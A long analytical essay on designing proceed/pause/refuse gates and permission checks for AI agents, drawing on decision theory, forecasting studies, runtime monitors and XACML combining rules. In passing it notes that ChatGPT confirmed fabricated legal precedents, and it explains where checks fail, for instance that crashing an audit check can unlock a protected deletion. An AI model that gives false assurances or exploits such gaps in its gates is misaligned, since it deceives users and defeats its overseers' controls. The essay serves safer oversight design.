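The value of a pause depends heavily on how often the robot then gives in. If it gave in a quarter of the time, with the other figures unchanged, pausing over an unsafe instruction would carry a loss of 6, and the pause region would shrink to 0.67–0.93. The region would vanish if the robot gave in 70 per cent of the time, even if it always handled clear instructions correctly. A reviewer who approves everything is worse still, because the gate incurs the loss from asking and then does what it would have done anyway, or something worse.

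After the reply, Derner's robot has to choose between executing and refusing, so the boundary returns to 5/6. At 0.9 the robot asks, and if the answer is vague and the probability stays at 0.9, it goes ahead. The two decisions are consistent because the robot could at first seek better information for a loss of 1 unit, but it can't ask again. A designer who finds this behaviour unacceptable can change the loss values or allow a second question.

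### Keeping an irreversible choice open

Sometimes the information will arrive whether or not anyone asks for it, and the only decision is whether to act before it does. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this problem in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of a natural area that a developer could build on irreversibly, either now or later, when people would know more about the benefits of preserving it. They showed that a planner who replaces the uncertain benefits with their average and compares the totals will build too readily.

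Suppose that building on a valley is worth 60, while preserving it is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing, and the planner will find out which next year. Preservation is worth 50 on average, so building is better if the planner must decide now. If the planner can wait a year, and the delay loses 5, they can preserve the valley if that proves to be worth 100 and build if it doesn't. The average of 100 and 60 is 80, and subtracting 5 for the delay leaves 75, which is 15 more than building at once.

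That advantage exists only because building is irreversible. If the planner could restore the valley for free, building now and restoring it when necessary would also achieve 80, without the loss from delay. Arrow and Fisher's argument therefore supports pausing before a permanent deletion or an irrevocable payment, but gives much less support to pausing before an edit that one keystroke can undo. The argument also requires that waiting keep both choices available. If a purchase offer expires at noon, pausing past noon has the same effect as refusing it.

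Good's theorem and Arrow and Fisher's argument both give a reason to wait only if a finding could change the decision. If next year's study couldn't persuade the planner to preserve the valley, the planner would lose 5 by waiting for it and gain nothing.

### Repeated pauses

Derner's robot may ask once, whereas Wald's sequential test allows any number of pauses. The test compares two hypotheses through the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the observations would be under one than under the other. The investigator starts the ratio at 1 and updates it by multiplication after each observation. The test ends in favour of one hypothesis if the ratio rises above an upper limit, and in favour of the other if it falls below a lower limit. Between the limits, the investigator pauses to take another observation.

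Suppose 10 per cent of the manufactured articles in a good lot are defective, compared with 30 per cent in a bad lot. Each defective article is three times as probable in a bad lot, so it multiplies the ratio by 3. Each sound one multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. The limits depend on the risks the buyer will tolerate. The upper limit is roughly the chance of rejecting a bad lot divided by the chance of rejecting a good one, and the lower limit is roughly the chance of accepting a bad lot divided by the chance of accepting a good one. If the buyer tolerates a 5 per cent risk of each mistake, the limits are 0.95/0.05 = 19 and 0.05/0.95 = 1/19.

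Three defective articles in a row take the ratio to 27, and the buyer rejects the lot. Twelve sound ones in a row take it just below 1/19, and the buyer accepts. If the first article is defective, the buyer needs 17 sound ones in a row after it to accept. Only doubtful lots need many inspections. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same two error rates needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true.

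Wald derives his limits from tolerated error rates, while Yao derives his thresholds from losses. A designer can also derive the sequential limits from losses by assigning a loss to each observation. The smaller that loss, the further apart the limits. A series of pauses can be worth starting even if no single observation would change the decision, because several together might. For example, finding one sound article isn't enough to accept a suspicious lot, but finding 17 can be. Derner's gate evaluates only one question ahead, so it would not account for the combined value of several questions and might act too soon.

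Wald's arithmetic assumes that each observation adds new evidence. Asking the same colleague about the same folder three times doesn't count as three observations, and multiplying the ratio three times would greatly overstate the evidence. The test eventually ends but has no fixed maximum length, and a particular lot can take much longer than average. A gate that pauses repeatedly therefore needs a limit on pauses and a fallback when it reaches that limit.

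### What has to hold for the thresholds to work

All these boundaries depend on calibrated probabilities, and the upper one is especially sensitive to errors. If Derner's robot assigns a probability of 0.96 to a group of instructions of which only 85 per cent are clear, it proceeds with an average loss of 3.0, when asking a question would have reduced that to 1.15. Checking calibration near a threshold this high takes a lot of data. Among 100 instructions that are each 95 per cent likely to be clear, chance alone typically shifts the observed share by about two percentage points, enough to move it across the threshold of 0.947.

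A coarse estimate can also make many decisions switch at once. One of Derner's methods puts the same question to a language model ten times and counts the answers. Even if all ten are "clear", the software reserves some probability for the other conditions, and a single fitted number determines how much. His robot executes the instruction if the probability of "clear" is above about 0.89 and asks otherwise. When nearly all votes are unanimous, a tiny change in the fitted number can make the robot pause on every unanimous "clear" vote instead of proceeding. For two of the six model configurations he tested, a gate based on the vote alone never executed a clear instruction.

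When the probabilities are inexact, Hendrickx and colleagues prefer a method for two-class problems that Tortorella published in 2000. The designer tries different thresholds on cases with known answers, counts how many good and bad cases each one accepts, and chooses the thresholds with the lowest total cost. With this method, the scores only need to rank cases correctly. But the designer needs enough cases with known answers, including enough bad ones, and they have to resemble the cases the gate will handle.

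The penalties also have to be right, but only relative to one another. Multiplying all six by ten changes neither threshold, so a designer doesn't need to value an injury in pounds, only to say how many needless questions would be as bad as one unsafe execution. Derner describes his figures as a preference rather than an estimate, and no operator of a working robot supplied them. Some penalties matter more than others. Doubling the penalty for refusing a clear instruction, from 4 to 8, lowers the refusal threshold from 0.40 to 0.22 and doesn't affect the upper threshold.

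Losses also change over time, and *Decision-theoretic rough sets based on time-dependent loss function* (2015) calculates thresholds that change with them. The loss from pausing is perhaps the least stable of the six, because it depends on who is available and how many other requests are waiting. If a team sets it at 1 on a quiet afternoon, the resulting thresholds will be wrong for a night with one person on call.

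Designers who can't agree on how to weigh pauses against errors can set a target error rate instead. Ndaoud and colleagues also study the reverse approach, which limits the share of undecided cases and seeks the lowest error rate. They prove that the lowest achievable error rate never rises as this limit is raised and that it changes without sudden jumps, so a designer can adjust the balance between errors and pauses gradually. Sometimes a classifier can meet a strict error target while leaving few cases undecided. For two classes with overlapping bell-shaped distributions, they compare the distance between the centres with the distance the target would require if the classifier had to decide every case. If the actual distance is more than half the required distance, the share of cases that the classifier must leave undecided shrinks towards zero as the target becomes stricter.

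A budget suits a team with a fixed number of reviewers, but it still implies a judgement about how bad a pause is compared with a mistake. If the team can review 100 requests a month, its thresholds will be the same as if it had chosen a particular value for how bad each pause is. Working out that value is a useful check. If it turns out that the thresholds treat a ten-minute question as half as bad as a lost database, the team probably needs more reviewers.

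## Is a probability more informative than three states?

A gate can use a calibrated probability and a loss matrix to calculate which of the three states has the lowest expected loss, but the probability can't be recovered from the state alone. With Derner's thresholds of 0.40 and 0.95, instructions that are 42 and 94 per cent likely to be clear both produce a pause. A reviewer who sees only the pause can't tell which instruction nearly met the threshold for proceeding.

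The lost detail matters most when somebody wants to reuse the assessment. Suppose an operator has logged only states and then revises the losses, which raises the upper threshold from 0.95 to 0.99. Some of the instructions logged as "proceed" had probabilities between those values and would now need a question first, but the operator can't tell which ones from the log. Derner tests his gate under ten other loss matrices. Such a test takes only arithmetic if the probabilities were recorded, but an engineer who had only the states would have to assess every instruction again.

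### What rounding loses

The best measurements of this loss come from political forecasting. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) asked whether intelligence analysts sacrifice accuracy when they write "moderate confidence" instead of a number. They begin with the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30 per cent, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy thought this meant the odds were good.

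Friedman and colleagues analysed 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in the Good Judgment Project, which competed in US government forecasting tournaments. The volunteers gave numerical probabilities for 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a particular date. Friedman and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 60 per cent scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. They then divided the probability scale into categories, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category, and calculated how much the average score on each question worsened. With three equal categories, for example, every forecast between 67 and 100 per cent became 83.3 per cent.

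| Forecasters | Three categories, mean loss | Three categories, median loss | Seven equal categories, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11.8% | 7.3% | 1.2% |
| Untrained individuals | 5.9% | 3.6% | 0.2% |
| Trained groups | 17.8% | 11.0% | 2.4% |
| Superforecasters | 236.1% | 54.7% | 10.2% |

Superforecasters are the top 2 per cent of performers each year. The median percentage increase in their error is a better guide than the mean, because a small increase is a very large percentage on questions where the original error was close to zero.

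The Brier score, where lower is better, shows why good forecasters lose most from rounding. If a forecast p is calibrated, replacing it with r raises the expected score by (p − r)². Rounding 0.60 to 0.50 raises it from 0.24 to 0.25, or about 4 per cent. Rounding 0.97 to 0.833 raises it from 0.029 to 0.048, or about 64 per cent. Skilled forecasters can more often justify a number close to 0 or 1. A gate's upper threshold is also close to 1 when a wrong action would do great harm, so a gate that rounds its estimates before comparing them with the threshold can make harmful mistakes.

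A gate that derives its state from exact probabilities and the right losses avoids this problem. Its categories have unequal widths, chosen so that every case in a category calls for the same action, so the state loses nothing for that one decision. The Brier score is proportional to the average loss of decision-makers whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the figures in the table are closer to measuring what other users lose when they receive somebody else's categories. The figures also come from rounding the volunteers' forecasts afterwards, so they don't show how the volunteers would have chosen among three words.

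Three categories can convey most of the information in a mediocre forecaster's probabilities. Friedman and colleagues looked for the smallest number of categories at which the loss from rounding was no longer statistically detectable. That number averaged about six per question. Among individuals, it was about 11 for a superforecaster and between three and four for a typical forecaster outside that group, although small losses are harder to detect when a forecaster has a short record. An engineer with a weak model may therefore gain little from passing on its probabilities to two decimal places.

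### Balanced evidence and missing evidence

A probability also leaves out how much evidence supports it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares two coins. One has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and nobody has tossed the other. The probability of heads on the next toss is arguably 0.5 for both, but only the first figure has much evidence behind it. John Maynard Keynes called the amount of evidence the weight of an argument, and held that new evidence increases the weight whether it raises or lowers the probability. Most later writers say "weight of evidence", but Peden (2018) avoids the phrase because lawyers use it for the balance of evidence, which Keynes wanted to distinguish from weight.

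A probability of 0.5 that a folder is in use could mean that the access log shows as many signs of use as of neglect, or that the log never loaded. A defender of single probabilities can reply that the two cases differ in how much new evidence would change the probability. Suppose someone starts by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. A head on the first toss raises the probability of another from 0.5 to 0.67, but after 50 heads in 100 tosses, one more head raises it from 0.5 to only 0.505.

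This reply is sound, but it implies that the gate needs more than the 0.5. A single number is enough to choose between acting and refusing, but whether to look further depends on how far new evidence could move that number. A probability based on almost no evidence can move a long way. Loading the missing log could easily change the decision about the folder, while reading another page of a log that already has a thousand entries probably couldn't.

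Another approach replaces the single number with a set of probabilities, called an imprecise probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee in which each member has a precise opinion. Every member says 0.5 for the well-tested coin, but their opinions on the untossed one cover the whole range from 0 to 1.

Sets of probabilities can produce a pause without anyone assigning a loss to pausing. Derner's losses give a binary gate a single boundary at 5/6. If the committee's probabilities for an instruction run from 0.7 to 0.9, some members favour proceeding and others favour refusing, so it makes sense to ask a reviewer. But a pause still takes the reviewer's time, and the range may be wide because no reviewer can answer the question. The designer eventually has to count that loss.

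The width of the range is also an unreliable measure of missing evidence. If two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased, the range may be wide even though there is plenty of evidence. The gate would still have to report whether the evidence was conflicting or missing.

Wide ranges can also fail to narrow. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* discusses this objection, which Roger White and Aron Vallinder have pressed, and uses "inertia" for the state of ambivalence in which a reasoner with such a range gets stuck. If the committee includes every possible opinion, some members will be so stubborn that a thousand tosses hardly move them, and the range will stay close to 0 to 1 however much evidence arrives. A gate built this way would pause over the same kind of request forever. Its designer can exclude the stubborn members, but then the gate's verdicts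 depend partly on a choice that the evidence didn't determine.

### Sets of answers

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that returns a set of answers instead of probabilities. An engineer chooses how often the set must contain the true answer, say 90 per cent. She takes 99 past requests with known answers and, for each one, records one minus the probability the model gave to the true answer. She then takes the 90th smallest of these figures. If it is 0.8, the set for a new request includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.2.

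With two possible answers, the sets correspond to the three states. If a request is 86 per cent likely to be safe, its set contains only "safe", and the gate proceeds. At 10 per cent, the set contains only "unsafe", and the gate refuses. At 70 per cent, the set contains both answers, and the gate pauses. KnowNo, a system for robots that plan with a language model, applies the same idea to candidate actions. As Derner describes it, the robot asks for help unless exactly one action is left in the set.

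A more accurate model can return an empty set. If the 90th smallest figure is 0.3, an answer needs a probability of at least 0.7 to be included, so a request whose two answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 gets neither. A gate that pauses only when the set contains both answers would have no instruction for this case.

The method is attractive because it works even if the model's scores aren't calibrated, as long as new requests come from the same source as the 99 old ones. But the guarantee covers all the sets together, and Ndaoud and colleagues point out that it doesn't ensure that sets with a single answer are accurate. Suppose 900 of 1,000 sets contain the correct answer, and 500 of the 1,000 contain both answers. Those 500 can't be wrong, so all 100 failures are among the other 500. If each of those contains one answer, the gate is wrong in a fifth of the cases it decides itself.

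Derner also objects that the guarantee covers sets of labels, not the losses from acting on them. He prefers calibrated probabilities because an operator can combine them with any loss matrix. He adds that the guarantee doesn't hold in a new domain, but this is a weaker reason to prefer probabilities, since calibration also gets worse when the cases change.

### A separate degree of indeterminacy

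In neutrosophic logic, which the mathematician Florentin Smarandache derived from a philosophy he proposed in 1995, every statement has degrees of truth, indeterminacy and falsity. The three are independent and needn't add up to one. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026) claim in *The Third Answer* that this allows the logic to represent states of knowledge that probability theory can't.

Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache apply it to chatbots that give wrong answers with complete confidence. In their main example, a New York lawyer used ChatGPT to find precedents and submitted six cases that didn't exist. When he had asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT said they were. They conclude that such systems have no mechanism for separating knowledge from invention. That conclusion is too strong, because Derner gets a usable estimate of doubt from small language models by asking the same question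 ten times and combining the votes with graded scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk.

A probabilist who accepts sets of probabilities already has a measure of indeterminacy, which is one minus the sum of the lowest probability of a statement and the lowest probability of its negation. If the probability that a folder is unused lies between 0.3 and 0.8, the lowest probability is 0.3 for "unused" and 0.2 for "used", so the indeterminacy is 0.5. The three numbers always add up to one because the third is calculated from the other two. Smarandache could object that this measure cannot represent evidence that strongly supports both sides, which he can write as a truth of 0.8 and a falsity of 0.7.

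It is hard to say what would make those figures right or wrong. An engineer can check a probability of 0.8 by counting how often statements given that probability turn out true, but there is no such count for an independent indeterminacy of 0.3 unless someone defines one. The indeterminacy score also does not specify an action. Derner lists a gate by Topal and Ayan that computes neutrosophic risk scores and chooses between authorising, escalating and denying. Topal and Ayan set the thresholds by searching for values that gave a low loss. The indeterminacy score may well be a useful input to such a search, but the losses still determine when the gate pauses.

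### When a number misleads

The calculations in favour of probabilities assume that the numbers are calibrated, and in one case in the forecasting data, rounding helped. Friedman and colleagues used seven equal categories, rounding forecasts in the top one, above about 86 per cent, to 93 per cent and those in the bottom one to 7 per cent. Across all forecasters, this raised the average error for these extreme forecasts by 3.4 per cent but lowered the median error by 0.5 per cent. With a logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, the median improved by 7.5 per cent. Rounding probably helped because it made overconfident forecasts less extreme. Superforecasters' extreme forecasts were justified, and the same rounding raised their median error by 32 per cent.

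Such results support using coarse categories when the estimator is poor, but they don't show that a three-state gate is safe from poor estimates. An overconfident model still makes the gate proceed when it should pause. The output "proceed" is no more reliable than the probability behind it, and it hides that probability from anyone who could have checked it.

A category is more trustworthy when it comes with a track record, such as "of the last 100 requests in this group, 97 were safe". Such records are easier to collect for three categories than for each percentage point of probability. If a team knows the outcomes of 300 requests, it might have about 100 for each state but only about three for each percentage point, which is too few to justify reporting 0.86 as distinct from 0.84.

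### Who should own the threshold?

Philosophers of science argued over a similar division of labour in the 1950s. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Richard Rudner (1953) assumed that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand much more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. He concluded that scientists make ethical judgements as part of their science.

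In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956) agreed that accepting a hypothesis involves ethics, but argued that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. The same probability that the batch is free of virus might justify giving it to pet monkeys but not to children. One hypothesis can bear on many actions, and the harm from a mistake depends on the action.

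Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.86 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.86, and that accepting this hypothesis requires the same kind of ethical judgement. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a statement about that belief. Rudner has a point about software, though, because somebody has to decide which cases to calibrate a model on and how much testing is enough before its numbers control a robot. With Derner's vote-only gates, a single fitted number determined whether the robot would carry out any clear instructions.

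Even so, Jeffrey's division is the better guide to who should set a gate's thresholds. The developer of a model can't know whether a customer will use its estimate to guard a folder that has a backup or the only copy of ten years of records. If the model returns only "proceed", "pause" or "refuse", the developer has in effect chosen one loss matrix for every customer. Derner has the operator set the losses and the model supply the probabilities. The operator shouldn't simply let whoever makes the request set the losses, because the loss may fall on others. The employee who wants space would lose little if the gate deleted another team's work.

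The thresholds should also be in the gate's code, not in the language model's instructions. Derner cites studies in which telling models the penalties for errors left their rate of abstention almost unchanged, or moved it in the right direction but by far too little. Rudner recommended that scientists be precise about their value judgements instead of making them intuitively. A team can do this by recording the losses behind each threshold and who set them.

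### Suspending judgement

"Undecided" may also be more than a region of the probability scale. The philosopher Jane Friedman argues that suspending judgement is an attitude in its own right, towards a question that a person is keeping open. Someone who has never thought about a question has no belief either way, but hasn't suspended judgement on it. On the rival view, suspending judgement is just having a middling degree of belief, such as 0.5.

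The rival view has difficulty with combined claims. Suppose an employee has no evidence about six unrelated folders and suspends judgement on whether each one is unused. If that means a probability of 0.5 for each, the probability that all six are unused is about 0.016. Yet the employee may seem just as undecided about the six together as about any one of them. A supporter of the rival view can reply that the employee should think it very unlikely that all six are unused. A set of probabilities avoids this result, because a range of 0 to 1 for each folder also gives a range of 0 to 1 for all six.

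A neutral probability can also depend on how someone describes the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Jake Chandler that applies, for example, to a 100-kilometre delivery that takes between one and two hours. If every journey time is equally likely, the chance that the delivery takes less than an hour and a half is one half. If every average speed between 50 and 100 kilometres an hour is equally likely, the chance is two thirds. An engineer who fills in a "neutral" probability when a log is missing has the same problem, and might do better to leave the field empty.

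Jane Friedman's view fits the pause in one respect: a request stays open while somebody looks into it. A probability doesn't record whether anyone is still looking. When Derner's robot goes ahead after a vague reply, the probability is the same as before it asked, but the state has changed from pause to proceed. A gate can also suspend judgement without pausing. If a folder has a good backup, for example, the gate can reasonably delete it while the question of who uses it is still open.

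### Storing both

A gate can keep both kinds of information by storing the probability and deriving the state from it. The executor receives only the state, so no other team has to write its own comparison with 0.5. The record holds the probability or a range, its supporting evidence, the date, and the versions of the model and the loss matrix. If the losses change, the gate can recompute the states without repeating the assessments.

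Suppose three folders are waiting for a decision when the company installs the backup from the earlier deletion example. The backup cuts the loss caused by a wrong deletion from 40 hours to half an hour.

| Probability that the folder is safe to delete | Basis | State before the backup | State after the backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | The log shows two outside visits | Pause | Proceed |
| 0.50 | The log did not load | Pause | Pause |
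| 0.99 | The log shows no outside visits, but a department head has not approved the deletion | Pause | Pause |

The three requests would look identical if the gate stored only their states, and somebody would have to reopen all of them. Storing only probabilities would let a program that recalculated the expected losses delete the third folder without approval. The gate therefore also has to store the reason for a pause, and check whether approval is missing before it compares losses.

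## What happens when several three-state checks are combined?

Real gates run many checks on one action. For the original deletion request, separate checks might read the access log, look for an audit and confirm that the employee has the right to delete the folder. Each check returns proceed, pause or refuse, but the executor needs one answer, so the designer must choose a rule for combining the results.

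### The most restrictive answer wins

A simple rule orders the states refuse, pause, proceed and returns the most restrictive one that any check gave. For two checks, it works like this:

| | Other check: proceed | Other check: pause | Other check: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One check: proceed** | Proceed | Pause | Refuse |
| **One check: pause** | Pause | Pause | Refuse |
| **One check: refuse** | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

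Replacing "proceed" with "true", "pause" with "unknown" and "refuse" with "false" turns this into the table for "and" in mathematician Stephen Kleene's strong three-valued logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic* links his 1938 work to partiality in computation, where some calculations never return an answer. If either of two statements is false, "both are true" is false whatever the other is. If one is true and the other unknown, the result depends on the unknown one.

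A gate that follows this table refuses to delete a folder under audit even if the access log didn't load, so nobody spends time tracing visits that couldn't change the answer. The encyclopedia article *Many-Valued Logics* also describes a weak version of Kleene's logic, in which any unknown input makes the output unknown. A gate built on the weak version would pause and ask a colleague about those visits unnecessarily.

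Under most-restrictive-wins, the order of the checks doesn't affect the result, and adding a check can never make the result less restrictive. A reviewer who resolves a pause should settle only the check that caused it. If the other team's lead confirms that nobody needs the folder, the gate should update that one answer and combine all the answers again, because the deletion may still lack a department head's approval.

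The rule needs a fallback for actions that no check covers. If a program starts from "proceed" and moves to a stricter answer only when a check returns one, it will run actions that nobody anticipated and wrote a check for.

### Where the truth tables mislead

Suppose one rule allows the deletion if no other team uses the folder, and another allows it if a team does, because the storage system then keeps a copy for that team. If the access log is missing, both conditions are unknown, so Kleene's table for "or" returns unknown and the gate pauses, even though deletion is acceptable either way. In his logic, "A or not A" is unknown whenever A is unknown, even though either A or not A must be true. Strong Kleene logic has no logical truths (formulas that are true whatever the values of their parts).

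The table for "and" causes a similar error. If one check requires a folder to be in active use and another requires it to be unused, no folder can pass both. Yet without the log both checks pause, so the combined result is also a pause, even though any answer from the reviewer would lead to a refusal.

Truth tables cause these errors because they use only the values of the parts and ignore how the parts are related. Probability theory takes that relation into account. If A and B are independent statements, each with a probability of 0.5, then "A or B" has a probability of 0.75, while "A or not A" has a probability of 1. Both inputs are 0.5 in each case, so a program needs to know how the statements are related before it can combine them. *Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics* traces a long dispute in artificial intelligence over such calculations to a confusion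 between degrees of belief and degrees of truth.

Most-restrictive-wins can also be too lenient, because it doesn't add up small doubts. Suppose ten checks look for ten independent hazards, and each gives a probability of 0.96 that its hazard is absent. This is above Derner's upper threshold of about 0.95, so every check returns "proceed", and so does the gate. But the probability that all ten hazards are absent is 0.96^10, or about 0.66. With Derner's costs, proceeding at that probability has an expected cost of 6.7, compared with 1.3 for pausing.

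### Monitors that consider every continuation

A program can avoid the "A or not A" error by checking every way the unknown facts could turn out. It proceeds if the action is acceptable in every case, refuses if it is acceptable in none, and otherwise pauses. This can take a lot of computation, because 20 unknown yes-or-no facts have more than a million combinations.

*Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) uses a definition of this kind for monitors, which are programs that check whether another program obeys a rule as it runs. The rules are written in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events. Given the events so far, a rule is true if every possible continuation satisfies it, false if none does, and inconclusive otherwise. "A backup eventually happens or it never does" is therefore true from the start, even though each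 half is inconclusive. The method translates each rule into a small state machine in advance, so the monitor doesn't have to list continuations while the program runs.

Bauer and colleagues give the example of a rule that nothing bad may happen before an initialisation step. A similar rule for an AI agent might be that it deletes nothing until a backup has finished. The rule becomes permanently false if a deletion comes first and permanently true if the backup finishes first. Until then, it is inconclusive. They argue that using only two values here would mislead a tester, who needs to know whether the program has satisfied the rule or could still break it.

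A gate shouldn't treat this "inconclusive" as a pause. It means only that the run so far could still turn out true or false, and an agent that had to wait for one of those verdicts could never start the backup that would produce it. The gate can instead work out what the verdict would be if the proposed action were added to the record of events, and refuse the action if that verdict is false. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, defines the verdict by what a particular observer can know from its observations, so a monitor that sees more events may reach true or false sooner.

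Some rules can't be settled by waiting. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) cites a suite of 97 rules based on common software specifications, 43 of which stay inconclusive whatever events occur. One such rule is that every request eventually gets an answer. The monitor can't report a violation, because a late answer could still arrive, and it can't confirm that the rule holds, because a new request could always follow. Adding a deadline would at least let the monitor detect a violation.

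Fischer's solution is a monitor that always returns true or false, with a confidence score. Fischer assumes that the system moves between a finite number of states with fixed probabilities, none below a known minimum. The monitor builds a model from the transitions it has observed and checks whether that model would satisfy the rule. The confidence score is based on how much better this model explains the record than the best model that gives the opposite verdict. Fischer proves that the verdict eventually becomes correct and that the confidence then grows without limit. The score resembles betting odds, but Fischer deliberately avoids assuming which systems are likely beforehand, so a designer would have to add that assumption before using the score with a loss matrix.

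### What a failed check could have changed

*eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (OASIS, 2017) defines a language in which organisations write rules about who may access what. It has four decisions: the usual Permit and Deny, NotApplicable when no rule covers the request, and Indeterminate when the software couldn't reach a decision, perhaps because information was missing.

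Policy writers choose an algorithm for combining rules. One such algorithm, deny-overrides, resembles most-restrictive-wins but also tracks what a failed rule could have returned. Suppose the employee has permission to delete the folder as its creator, and a rule that lets department heads delete any folder fails because the staff directory is down. That rule could only have permitted the deletion, so the result is still Permit. If the failed rule instead protects folders under audit, it could have denied the deletion, so the result is Indeterminate.

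The choice of algorithm matters a lot. In the first three result columns below, one rule permits the deletion and another prohibits it or fails.

| Algorithm | Second rule prohibits | Second rule is a prohibition that fails | Second rule is a permission that fails | No rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Deny | Indeterminate | Permit | NotApplicable |
| Permit-overrides | Permit | Permit | Permit | NotApplicable |
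| Deny-unless-permit | Permit | Permit | Permit | Deny |
| Permit-unless-deny | Deny | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| First-applicable, working permission listed first | Permit | Permit | Permit | NotApplicable |
| First-applicable, working permission listed last | Deny | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | NotApplicable |

Deny-unless-permit permits the deletion when two rules conflict, despite its strict-sounding name. Under permit-unless-deny, anyone who can crash the audit check can get a protected folder deleted. Such details are easy to miss in prose, and Ramli, Nielson and Nielson wrote a formal definition of XACML because English descriptions lead to misinterpretation.

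A missing value can also produce a definite answer before any algorithm runs. Suppose a prohibition covers folders whose audit status is "open". If the status is missing, XACML by default treats the comparison in the rule's target (the part that selects which requests it covers) as false. The prohibition then doesn't apply, so the creator's permission determines the result. The policy writer has to mark the status as required to get Indeterminate instead.

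Other software has to act on an Indeterminate result, so the result alone does not pause anything. OASIS lets the basic version of that software respond in any way. A "deny-biased" version allows an action only on Permit, and a "permit-biased" version refuses one only on Deny. XACML comes closest to a pause when the decision software lists the missing values and the requesting software resubmits the request with those values added. The decision software must not list a value that the original request supplied, which prevents the exchange from repeating endlessly. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft successor to XACML, keeps the same four decisions.

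### Questions that an allow rule cannot silence

Claude Code checks a programmer's rules in the order deny, ask, allow, so the most restrictive matching rule wins. AgentScope, a toolkit for building agents, makes an exception for some approval requests. It checks the user's deny and ask rules first, lets calls that only read data run, then applies the tool's own check, and finally checks the user's allow rules. An allow rule can override an ordinary approval request from the tool's check, so a user who has permanently approved a command doesn't have to approve it each time. It can't override a request that the developer has marked as a safety question.

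This distinction makes sense because an allow rule gives general permission, while a safety check can detect a danger in a particular call. A user who allows file edits in general probably hasn't considered an edit to a system folder. One drawback of AgentScope's order is that an ask rule can prompt the user about a call that the tool's own check would have refused, because AgentScope uses the first decisive answer. The toolkit also has a mode for agents running without a user, in which an ask rule becomes a refusal.

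A check needs a way to return no decision. LimeCloud's *Permission Decision*, part of a draft standard for agent tools, calls this result "passthrough", which leaves the decision to another layer. The draft also recommends recording whether an automated classifier can approve, deny or only recommend. A gate could then use that record to ignore the failure of a classifier that cannot deny, much as deny-overrides does.

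Order matters more when a check can rewrite an action. According to Strands Agents' *strands.interventions.actions*, later checks receive the changed call, so earlier checks may have approved a different command from the one that runs. A designer can prevent this by running the earlier checks again after any change.

### How pauses accumulate

Suppose each of ten independent checks pauses 2 per cent of actions and refuses none. An action proceeds only if it passes all ten, which has a probability of 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. Together, the checks therefore pause about 18 per cent of actions, even though each team can truthfully say that its own check rarely interrupts anyone. With 20 checks, the figure is about 33 per cent. To keep the total at 2 per cent with ten checks, each could pause only about 0.2 per cent of actions.

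An agent that takes 20 actions to finish a task faces 200 checks. If the checks are independent, it has less than a 2 per cent chance of finishing without a pause. So many prompts may also affect how carefully reviewers read each one.

The share of actions the gate pauses depends on how much the checks' pauses overlap. If ten checks each pause 2 per cent of actions, the gate pauses 2 per cent when they all pause the same actions and 20 per cent when no two pause the same action. Most real sets of checks probably fall in between. Suppose all ten read the access log, which fails to load for 1 per cent of actions, and their other pauses are independent. If each check still pauses 2 per cent of actions, the gate pauses about 10.6 per cent. When the log fails, the reviewer should receive one message about it instead of ten.

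Checks that pause on the same actions produce fewer pauses overall, but they may also miss the same unsafe actions. If two checks each miss 10 per cent of unsafe actions and their misses are independent, an unsafe action has a 1 per cent chance of passing both. If both miss the same actions, the chance is 10 per cent, and the second check adds no protection.

### Pooling the evidence before deciding

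Another design has each check report evidence instead of a state, combines the evidence into one probability and decides once. If 2 per cent of instructions are unsafe and the rest are clear, the odds that an instruction is clear start at 49 to 1. A warning that is three times as common among unsafe instructions divides the odds by 3, and a reassuring finding that is twice as common among clear ones multiplies them by 2. With Derner's costs, the gate proceeds when the odds are better than 18 to 1 and refuses when they are worse than 2 to 3. The last column assumes that each warning would make a separate check pause.

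| Findings | Odds that the instruction is clear | Pooled decision | Separate checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One warning | 16 to 1 | Pause | Pause |
| One warning and one reassuring finding | 33 to 1 | Proceed | Pause |
| Four warnings | 0.6 to 1 | Refuse | Pause |

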